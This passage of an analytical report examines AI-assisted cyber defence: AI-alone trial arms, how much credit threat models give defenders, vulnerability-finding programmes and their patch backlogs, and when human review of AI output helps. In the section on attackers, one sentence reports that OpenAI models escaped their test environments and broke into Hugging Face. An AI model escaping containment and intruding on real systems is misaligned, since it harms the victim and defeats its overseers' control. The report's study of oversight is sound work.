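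Most of the money in these trials goes on people, and an AI-alone arm has no participants. In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone added 18 answers for the scorers to grade, against 244 from doctors. The larger expense is elicitation, or getting the AI to perform at its best, which may take months of engineering if researchers have to build a good agent and refine its instructions before the trial. A plain prompt avoids that expense but may give a low score that readers mistake for the AI's limit.

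Results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and newer models were available by the time its results appeared in February 2026. On Zero Energy, the AI's score went from no successes with one model to success in every completed run with its successors, so an AI-alone score may go out of date as fast as any other.

Researchers can cheaply rerun the AI-alone arm with a new model on the same cases if they have kept the cases private. Testing another model in the assisted arm means recruiting a new group of people, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees explained. A new AI-alone score doesn't show how people would do with the new model, but a large rise would be a good reason to run another trial.

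The strongest objection to an AI-alone arm is that it can test an arrangement no defender would adopt. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. A company may be unwilling to let an agent shut down its servers without approval, while an attacker has no such worry about the victim's servers. A reader could also mistake the AI-alone score for a forecast of how defenders will perform.

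This is a reason to label the score clearly, but the AI-alone arm is still useful. Even where nobody intends to automate, the score helps explain why a trial found no uplift, and researchers can score what the AI recommends without letting it act.

A trial of physical work usually can't include a full AI-alone arm, but a partial test can still help, as the chat logs in Hong and colleagues' trial suggest. The models gave novices usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling pieces of DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Asking the models the same questions in prompts written by experts would show whether the models lacked the knowledge or the novices' prompts were poor.

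*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do instead of testing whether uplift occurred. Small laboratory studies can seldom do more than that. But the two aims don't conflict, because researchers need the same records of people's behaviour to calculate d and f.

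The case for including an AI-alone arm is strong for digital tasks with answers that experts or software can score, because the arm adds little to the cost of recruiting people. Where the arm isn't feasible, researchers should say so and avoid claims about how much defenders could eventually gain.

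## Defender credit: may a threat model assume that defenders perform as well as the model?

A threat model describes who might attack, what they could do and what stands in their way. When AI strengthens attackers, the threat model also needs a figure for how much AI strengthens the defence. The level it assumes is the defender credit, and the easiest figure to use is the model's own test score. The argument for using that score has four premises:

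1. The model can do the defensive task at a measured level.
2. Defenders have access to the model.
3. In defenders' hands, the model performs at that level.
4. Its findings lead to action, such as an installed patch (a software update that removes a flaw).

If all four premises hold, a threat model may assume that defenders perform as well as the model. In practice each premise tends to hold only in part, and the losses compound. Suppose a model finds 80% of the serious flaws in the code it scans, half of the organisations at risk have it, people discard a tenth of its correct findings, and 60% of the fixes reach users in time. Defenders then fix 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the flaws in time, so a threat model that assumed 80% would overstate their performance almost fourfold.

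### What automated systems can do

The best public test of the first premise is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source software for vulnerabilities and writing patches without human help. The organisers had written most of the 63 vulnerabilities for the contest, so they knew how many there were to find.

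According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA says the systems patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified in the final, but 43 is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 found.

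These totals combine all seven systems, but a defender would probably run only one. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found from the contest's records that the winner failed on every challenge from one Java project without reporting an error. The group, which includes members of the competing teams and of a company that helped run the contest, concludes that stability explains most of the differences in score. The second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway through, possibly because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

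Zhang, Park and colleagues also ran two general patching agents on the same vulnerabilities, and two experts checked every patch that had passed the automatic tests. Twenty of the 53 patches from Anthropic's Claude Code (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from the other agent (46%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of rounds but didn't fix its cause. Another prevented a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Among the more accurate contest systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

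In real software nobody knows how many flaws exist, so companies can report how many of a model's findings are genuine, but not how many flaws it missed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source code. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix.

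The models also overstate how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Garrity (2026) of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compares Claude's ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. An assessor who counts every finding that Claude rated severe would therefore give defenders too much credit.

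### Who has the models

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their most capable cyber models to approved defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. The programme had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

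Counting members understates the protection, because many of them maintain software that other organisations use. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. A threat model could assume that defenders have access when it covers those members' software, but not when it covers a small company's own code. Small companies can still use publicly available models, which can also find many flaws.

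OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access, Blue and Red. Blue is recommended for most defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests in a test, such as developing a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

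Diario TI's *OpenAI amplía Daybreak y reserva GPT-5.6-Cyber para investigadores verificados* (2026) notes that the 95% figure measures how often the model agrees to answer, not whether its exploits work, and that no one has published an independent check of it. The test consists of the requests most likely to trigger a refusal. Blue users can still use the model to review code, analyse malware and investigate incidents, so a threat model could assume that they have it for that work but not for testing whether a flaw is exploitable.

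Refusals have caused problems for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, an architect at the security company Illumio says that staff responding to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, could not use frontier models.

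Attackers can avoid such limits by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Some security researchers say this leaves Blue users at a disadvantage, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The size of the disadvantage depends on how far the open-weight models trail the restricted ones.

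Even free tools spread slowly. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that Theori, which placed third, had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators to hunt for flaws. Some operators thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission.

### What the models achieve in defenders' hands

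Complementarity failure bears on the third premise, that the model performs as well in defenders' hands as it does alone. If U is the defenders' unaided score, M is the model's score alone and s is the share of the model's lead that people gain by using it, their assisted score is

U + s(M − U).

Defenders perform as well as the model only if s, the share of the gap between unaided defenders and the model that assistance closes, is at least 100%. In the three physician comparisons described earlier, s was 11%, 50% and 91%. In Bono's phishing trial it was about 65%, because analysts gained 15.5 of a possible 24 points. If defenders score 60 unaided and the model scores 80 alone, these shares give assisted scores of roughly 62, 70, 78 and 73.

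The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Defenders with a good model usually deserve more credit than defenders without one, but less than the model's own score. An assessor without a trial of similar defenders can justify a wide range but not a single number, because only one of the four figures comes from defensive work and s may change with a new model.

Automation can make this assumption valid. If the model's answer takes effect unchanged, the assistance gap for that step is zero. Microsoft's phishing agent works this way when it closes the emails it judges harmless, so a threat model could credit that step with the agent's own score. It couldn't do so for the emails that analysts review.

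Finding vulnerabilities is already largely automated, since a model can search code on its own and people then check its findings. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The comparison is rough because the two versions contained different code, but a gain of that size would be hard to explain if Mozilla's staff had been getting little out of the model.

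Defenders have more reason to keep people involved when an agent can change live systems. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments without access to sensitive production systems, and to have risky actions reviewed before the agent carries them out. A company that follows this advice can automate the search for flaws, but a threat model cannot assume that the company will repair its servers as well as the agent does when tested alone.

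### From a finding to an installed patch

On current evidence, the weakest premise is that findings lead to action. The table uses two readings of Anthropic's dashboard, one from May, as quoted on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026), and one from November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

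Over those 164 days, the patched share doubled, but the backlog tripled because reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and patches by only about three. Reports actually grew somewhat faster than that, since Anthropic removed duplicates from the total in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

Some of the backlog is ordinary delay. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. But Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) and objects that Anthropic has not released the details needed to check it.

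The delay begins before maintainers hear of a flaw. By November, outside firms had reviewed about one-sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the pace. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Maintainers are also short of people. IT-Administrator's *Daybreak* cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard University study of widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the year's code. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) reports that HackerOne, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, paused its programme for core internet software in March 2026 because flaws were being found faster than they were fixed.

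Patching is faster when the organisation that finds a flaw owns the code. Anthropic says that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the speed to customers fixing their own software. It also says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average includes only flaws that already have a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

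Developers of AI models can also do more of the work themselves. In November, OpenAI said that its new GPT-6 Cyber had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched all of them, while TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues, at a cost of $1.2 million. If CyberScoop is right, maintainers can keep up when they receive a working fix with each finding.

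A published patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic says its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the patches. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to update, but attackers may not need those details. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, quoted by The Hacker News, claims that AI can turn the difference between old and patched code into a working exploit in 30 minutes. If he is even roughly right, publishing a patch exposes everyone who has not yet installed it.

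Operators of critical infrastructure may take especially long to install patches, because they often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test and which may be impossible to patch. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA's programme manager considers it a great advantage for such operators that the contest systems can test their own patches. None of these programmes measures the time to installation, so a threat model needs a separate estimate for each kind of user.

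Defenders can sometimes act before a patch is ready. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in 2026 to deal with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The maintainers wrote the fixes, while companies such as Cloudflare and Wiz helped prepare protections before the announcement. Wiz had found both flaws independently, so an attacker might have too.

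### Whether attackers also fall short

One objection to these discounts is that attackers also do worse with the model than it does alone, as the biology novices often did. If so, discounting only the defenders' performance would make AI look more helpful to attackers than it is.

The reply is right about method, but the evidence for it comes from beginners, such as those novices and the players in the campus hacking contest. Professional criminals and state hackers don't volunteer for trials, and there seems to be no public evidence on how much worse they perform than the models they use.

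A defender may reply that attackers can let the agent run on its own. Suppose an agent breaks into 5% of the companies it targets. An attacker who sends it against 1,000 companies gets into 50 and may lose little from the other 950 attempts. But a company whose agent makes a damaging mistake on 5% of 1,000 servers has 50 broken servers, which could be disastrous.

Some evidence suggests that attackers could let AI agents work alone while defenders still check their agents' work. In AISI's tests, agents took over a simulated company network without human help, and OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environments broke into Hugging Face. That incident shows that agents can break into a real company when nobody directs them to, but not that criminals will choose to work this way. Companies might refuse to install an agent's repairs without checking them, given the rate of wrong patches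 in the AI Cyber Challenge.

Tolerance for error depends on the consequences of an error in each task, so attackers do not always tolerate more errors than defenders do. A spy who wants to remain hidden can't use a clumsy agent that sets off alarms, and a would-be biological attacker can't hand laboratory work to a chatbot. Defenders can accept errors that are easy to undo. A false report of a flaw takes up a reviewer's time, and a company can release an email that its agent has wrongly quarantined.

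### Three levels of credit

Assessors can choose between three levels of defender credit, each of which needs different evidence.

| Level | Assumption | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Defenders do as well as they do without AI | Defenders have no useful model, or a trial large enough to detect a meaningful uplift found none |
| Assisted | Defenders do as well as similar professionals do with the model | A trial with the same model and normal working conditions, plus the share of defenders who have access |
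| Automated | The step reaches the AI's own score | An AI-alone score on realistic cases, plus records showing that defenders let the agent act, that it runs reliably and that they can bear the cost of its errors |

An organisation can deserve different levels of credit for different steps. A software company that runs one of the AI Cyber Challenge systems on its own code could claim automated credit for finding the kinds of flaws used in the contest, based on that system's score rather than the seven teams' total. It could claim assisted credit for repairs that its engineers review. To claim credit for users installing the update, it would need data on how quickly they installed earlier ones.

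Where evidence is missing, the cautious choice is to credit defenders only with what they can do without AI, and attackers with everything an autonomous agent can do. Together these assumptions give a worst case, which can be useful if the assessor labels it as one but misleading if a reader takes it for a forecast.

#### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model without cyber restrictions. Attackers currently attempt 500 serious intrusions a year against a group of companies, and defenders stop 60% of them, so 200 succeed. The developer will release the model only if the number of successful intrusions does not rise.

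With the new model, attackers could attempt 1,000 intrusions a year if agents ran autonomously, or 600 if the attackers had to direct the model. Defenders would stop 60% of these unaided, 70% with the model's help, and 85% if an agent could respond by itself. The table shows how many intrusions would succeed.

| Defender credit | Attackers run agents on their own | Attackers direct the model themselves |
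|---|---|---|
| Unaided (60% stopped) | 400 | 240 |
| Assisted (70% stopped) | 300 | 180 |
| Automated (85% stopped) | 150 | 90 |

If attackers run agents on their own, the developer would release the model under automated credit and withhold it under assisted or unaided credit. If the developer assumes defenders will stop 85% of attempted intrusions, as the agent does alone, but companies have analysts approve every response and therefore stop only 70%, successful intrusions would rise from 200 to 300.

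By the symmetry argument, assisted credit is enough to justify release if attackers have to direct the model themselves. The developer therefore needs evidence about how both attackers and defenders will use the model.

The result also depends on defenders' access to AI. Suppose attackers run agents on their own, some companies let their agents respond alone, and the rest have AI-assisted analysts. Successful intrusions stay at or below 200 only if at least two-thirds of the companies automate their response. If the rest have no AI, at least four-fifths must automate.

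The calculation also leaves out the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly shut down 400 working systems a year, and the developer counted each shutdown as an eighth as bad as an intrusion, the harm would equal 50 more intrusions. The automated total would rise from 150 to 200, exactly the limit. If the developer gave shutdowns any more weight, the total would exceed the limit and the decision to release would be reversed.

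## Human in the loop: what review adds when the AI is more accurate

Organisations keep a human in the loop to catch an AI's errors before its output takes effect, but reviewers can also make the output worse. In Bono's phishing trial, as reconstructed earlier, analysts reviewed every verdict and lowered accuracy from 92% to about 83%. The result might have been different if they had reviewed only some of the verdicts, or if their job had been to approve actions instead of answers.

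### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person reads | Errors the person has no chance to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | Every case | None |
| Review what the AI flags | Cases the AI marks as a problem | Problems the AI misses |
| Review what the AI is unsure of | Cases where the AI's confidence is low | Errors the AI makes confidently |
| Monitor and stop | Alarms and summaries of the system's work | Errors that do their damage before anyone stops the system |

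When a person approves every output, their review raises accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. If the AI is 96% accurate, the reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

Reviewing only what the AI flags, as analysts do with Microsoft's phishing agent, saves a lot of time where real problems are rare.

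If people review only the uncertain cases, the AI has to give a confidence score for each case, and someone has to choose the score below which a case is reviewed.

A person who monitors the system doesn't judge individual answers, so they neither correct errors nor introduce them. Engineers sometimes call this arrangement "human on the loop". The system is as accurate as the AI alone until the person notices a problem and stops the system.

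An organisation can combine these arrangements. A security team might let an AI quarantine emails while someone monitors it, send its uncertain verdicts to an analyst, and require a manager's approval before the AI disconnects a server.

### Sending the expert only the uncertain cases

Suppose an AI is confident about 90% of its cases and gets 96% of those right. On the other 10%, it gets 55% right, and an expert would get 75% right. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI alone answers 864 + 55 = 919 correctly (91.9%). If the expert takes over the 100 uncertain cases, the total is 864 + 75 = 939 (93.9%).

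This is complementarity, unless the expert would also have been right on at least 96% of the cases where the AI was confident. The next table adds two arrangements in which reviewers see the AI's answers and behave like Bono's analysts, who corrected half of the agent's errors and changed 14% of its correct answers.

| Arrangement | Right answers out of 1,000 | Cases a person reads |
|---|---|---|
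| AI alone | 919 | 0 |
| Reviewers check every answer | 831 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers check only the uncertain answers | 934 | 100 |
| Expert answers the uncertain cases | 939 | 100 |

The same reviewers lower the score when they check every answer and raise it when they check only the uncertain ones. Bono's analysts were nearly four times as likely to correct an error as to change a right answer to a wrong one, so their review helps only where the AI gives fewer than about four right answers for every wrong one. The AI gives about 1.2 on the uncertain cases and 24 on the confident ones. This calculation assumes that the analysts would behave the same way on both kinds of case.

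#### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Routing low-confidence cases to an expert helps only if the expert does better than the AI on those cases. If the AI's confidence carried no information, the 100 cases sent to the expert would be a random sample, and the AI would have been right on 91.9% of them. An expert who is right 75% of the time would lower the number of correct answers from 919 to 902 out of 1,000.

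Overconfidence does less damage. If the AI is wrongly confident about half of the hard cases, only 50 reach the expert and the total is 929 right answers, a gain of 10 instead of 20. The AI's answers to the other 50 take effect without review, and only 55% of them are right.

Aref and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people an AI's confidence helped when the confidence was well calibrated and hurt when it was not. Peng and colleagues' theorem implies that calibration alone isn't enough. Designers of the routing also need to know how accurate the expert is on cases that are hard for the AI, some of which will be hard for everyone. If that accuracy is 55% or lower, routing gains nothing.

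A team can test the AI's confidence by checking a random sample of the cases it handled alone. In the example, the AI handles 900 of every 1,000 cases alone, so a 2% sample is 18 cases. After 10,000 total cases, the team would have checked 180 and would expect to find about 7 errors if the AI were still 96% accurate, or about 18 if its accuracy had slipped to 90%. These checks have to be more careful than an ordinary review, because on a yes-or-no question, an expert who is less accurate than the AI is usually wrong when the two disagree.

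### The argument for removing the reviewer

The trials suggest a simple argument:

1. The AI alone makes fewer errors than people who review its answers.
2. Fewer errors mean less harm.
3. The AI will do as well at work as it did in the test.
4. Judging the AI's answers is all that the reviewer does.
5. Removing the reviewer therefore reduces harm.

The strongest premise is that the AI alone makes fewer errors, which is true in many experiments and on average in both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. But in most of those experiments, a person made the final decision on every case. The routing example shows why an AI can outperform that arrangement and still do worse than one in which the person reads a tenth of the cases.

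#### Rare and costly errors

An average score can hide a few errors that matter more than all the others. Suppose an AI handling 10,000 alerts makes 100 errors, 5 of them disastrous, and adding a reviewer results in 150 errors, 2 of them disastrous. The AI alone is more accurate, but review reduces total harm if a disastrous error is more than about 18 times as bad as an ordinary one.

Errors this rare seldom appear in trials. In a trial of 1,000 alerts, the AI would have about a 60% chance of making no disastrous errors.

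However, this objection supports human review only if the reviewer catches those errors, and Bono's analysts missed nearly half of the planted attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. When disastrous errors come from a known type of case, an organisation can send all cases of that type to a person, however confident the AI is.

#### Attackers who adapt

A test uses a fixed set of cases, but attackers change their methods when one stops working. Suppose an AI misses one kind of attack, which makes up 2% of the attacks in a test, and catches the other 98%. If attackers switch to that kind until it makes up half of all attacks, the same AI catches only 50%. If many companies use the same AI, an attack that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at others.

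Analysts can notice a new kind of attack only if they see examples. If they read only the emails the AI flags, or only its uncertain cases, they never see the attacks it confidently clears. Randomly checking cleared emails helps with this too. If analysts read a random 2% of cleared emails and recognise three-quarters of the attacks they read, they have about a 53% chance of finding at least one of 50 such attacks.

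Attackers adapt to people too, and phishing emails are designed to fool them. The foreword to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of security operations centres, estimates that attackers adapt in hours, while the centres take years. Attackers' adaptation is therefore a reason to keep checking the AI, but not evidence that a person reading every verdict would do better.

#### Judging an answer and authorising an action

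The trials measure the accuracy of verdicts, such as whether an email is malicious. At work, somebody also has to decide what to do about a verdict, and the right decision depends on consequences that aren't part of the verdict.

A response that costs D and prevents harm H is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above D/H. Suppose an intrusion would cost a hospital £1 million. Cutting one laptop off from the network costs £1,000, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. Shutting down the central booking system costs £980,000, so it is worthwhile only above 98%. If an AI correctly estimates a 95% probability of an intrusion, that justifies cutting off the laptop but not shutting down the booking system.

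*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a university security operations centre where analysts used an AI agent on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. Each of the agent's drafts ended with a recommended action. Analysts used all or part of the draft's text on 98 of the tickets, but on 34 they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. They reused almost as much of the text on those 34 as on the rest, so they seem to have accepted the agent's investigation but rejected its recommended response.

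Software can also weigh the drawbacks of an action if someone records them. The prototype in *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks ways of containing an attack by urgency, likely effectiveness and effect on the business, including how much downtime a system can tolerate. A person still has to approve the action, but a manager who has set the downtime limits in advance has already made much of the decision and doesn't need to read every alert.

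The argument for removing the reviewer is therefore good for routine verdicts when the AI is reliably confident and the consequences are easy to undo. For other work, it shows at most that having a reviewer approve every output is a poor arrangement.

### Reasons to keep people

Some reasons for keeping people involved do not depend on whether they would score higher than the AI in a test.

Human review can add knowledge of the organisation. The university's agent was uncertain about 40 of the 108 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule that detects Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The agent had reason to be suspicious, but the analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels.

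Analysts changed the agent's verdict on 36 tickets, in 34 cases to a less serious one. Nobody independently checked which alerts were real attacks, so the analysts may have been applying local knowledge or dismissing warnings too easily. Local knowledge may also stop being a reason for review once someone writes it down. The analysts could edit the agent's standing instructions, and one added sentence about student tunnels might have settled most of the 15 cases.

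**Limits on irreversible actions.** Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data that has no copy, gives reviewers fewer decisions and more time for each. An organisation can also withhold the AI's ability to act, which works even if the reviewer notices nothing. The university's agent could look up records but not change anything, so a failed run wasted an investigation and did no other damage.

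**Skills for when the AI fails.** If the AI stops working, or attackers find a way past it, someone has to do the task without it. Managers at the university gave the agent only to analysts with at least six months' experience, because newcomers were more likely to miss its mistakes. Those analysts had learned the work by doing it themselves. If an AI handles all the routine alerts, the next group of analysts may never gain the experience they need to review the AI's work.

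When a decision harms someone, that person needs somebody who can explain it, correct it and answer for it. In the university's centre, the analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI supplied wrong information. But in an organisation, responsibility can also fall on the manager who chose the AI and set its limits. Accountability therefore requires a named person, but that person doesn't have to approve each output.

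**Legal duty.** Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which can be lawful but must meet strict requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
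- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so any of the four arrangements could comply.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two checkers made independent mistakes and each accepted half of the wrong matches and 86% of the right ones, as Bono's analysts did with the agent's verdicts, together they would accept 25% of the wrong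 matches and 74% of the right ones. That trade makes sense where acting on a wrong match is much worse than missing a right one. But two people looking at the same pair of faces would often make the same mistake, so the second check would add less.

The article asks for people to have the power to override the AI, but they can have that power and still override it wrongly. They can also know about automation bias without knowing which answers are wrong. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places the awareness duty mainly on the companies that provide AI systems, and so does not adequately address system design and conditions of use as causes of the bias. It also argues that this duty will probably be hard to enforce.

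### Reviewers who cannot detect errors

These reasons all assume that the person can do something useful when it matters. Bainbridge questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

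Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether each decision is right. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She thought operators could at best judge whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable.

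Taking over is also hard. Operators lose skills they don't use, and those who haven't been controlling the process lack up-to-date knowledge of its state. In some plants, manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual problem that needs more skill than average.

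Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She ended with the irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

In the routing example, an expert who receives only the hardest tenth of the cases gets no practice on the rest, and Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. If the expert's accuracy on the uncertain cases fell from 75% to 65%, half of the gain from routing would disappear. Having experts work some ordinary cases without the AI would take time, but it would keep them in practice and provide the random check on the AI's confidence.

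*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields about thirty years later. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

Her argument applies less to some kinds of review. Analysts who check a queue of emails are not monitoring a dial that rarely moves, and some answers are easier to check than to produce. Running an exploit, for example, shows whether a software flaw is real, however the AI found it. Review is closest to impossible when checking an answer takes as much skill as finding it, as in diagnosis, and no quick test exists.

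#### Human oversight as a source of blame

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that people must keep discretion over the decision, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of the three approaches has good evidence behind it. An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without looking at it. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. When US judges depart from the advice of risk-assessment software, the change is usually harmful, often because they detain people it recommended for release. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they actually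 were.

Frequent agreement with an accurate AI is weak evidence that a review is not real, though guidance on "meaningful" review sometimes treats it as a sign of this. If an AI is 99% accurate and a reviewer overrides 10% of its answers, at least nine in ten of those overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame for their errors onto frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use.

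A reviewer who can't detect errors gives the organisation someone to blame without making its decisions safer. This weakens the accountability argument for human review, because it is unfair to hold a person responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

Green's evidence comes mostly from tools that predict risk or match faces, some of them far less accurate than the AI systems in the recent trials. He also reports an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. People can evidently be useful reviewers in some settings, so the organisation has to find out whether its own is one of them.

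Green would put that duty on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify its decision in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm. He argues that if an algorithm is not good enough to use without a reviewer, the usual remedy is to improve it or stop using it.

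### Who approves automatic responses in security operations

Security teams still rely heavily on human approval. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 security operations centre staff at 17 organisations in Europe and the United States. Most valued language models for repetitive work, such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions, such as detecting and analysing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation.

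The interviewees also feared that review would become less effective as staff came to rely on AI. They worried more about missed attacks than about false alarms, which have long been the main complaint in these centres. They blamed this risk less on the models than on human habits and their centres' poor preparation. They were still willing to adopt the models, partly because competition left them little choice. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of these opinions concern models that are now old.

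Most available figures on who approves a response to a cyberattack come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, found that 14% of the security professionals it surveyed let AI act independently, including taking some steps to contain an attack or repair the damage. Another 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% let it only make recommendations. Executives were more likely to think their AI acted independently (18%), so some may be wrong about who approves its actions.

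Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* reports that adoption of automated incident response had reached 39%. That doesn't contradict Darktrace's 14%, because an automated response can still wait for someone's approval, or follow fixed rules with no AI. In the same survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. A person can distrust a tool without having seen it fail badly, so Swimlane is wrong to infer that the other 37% trust AI. Swimlane sells security automation, and the survey's author works at Prophet Security, another vendor, according to *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026).

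Many teams have not settled who should check the AI. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a sponsor's summary of Crowley's survey, reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The survey had 444 respondents, according to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*. None of these surveys measures whether approval prevents damage.

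#### Speed

Approval takes time that defenders may not have. The usual measure of how long they have is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to others. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* cites an average of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds, both from the security company CrowdStrike. A team that needs half an hour to investigate an alert can't approve a response in time to stop the average intruder from spreading.

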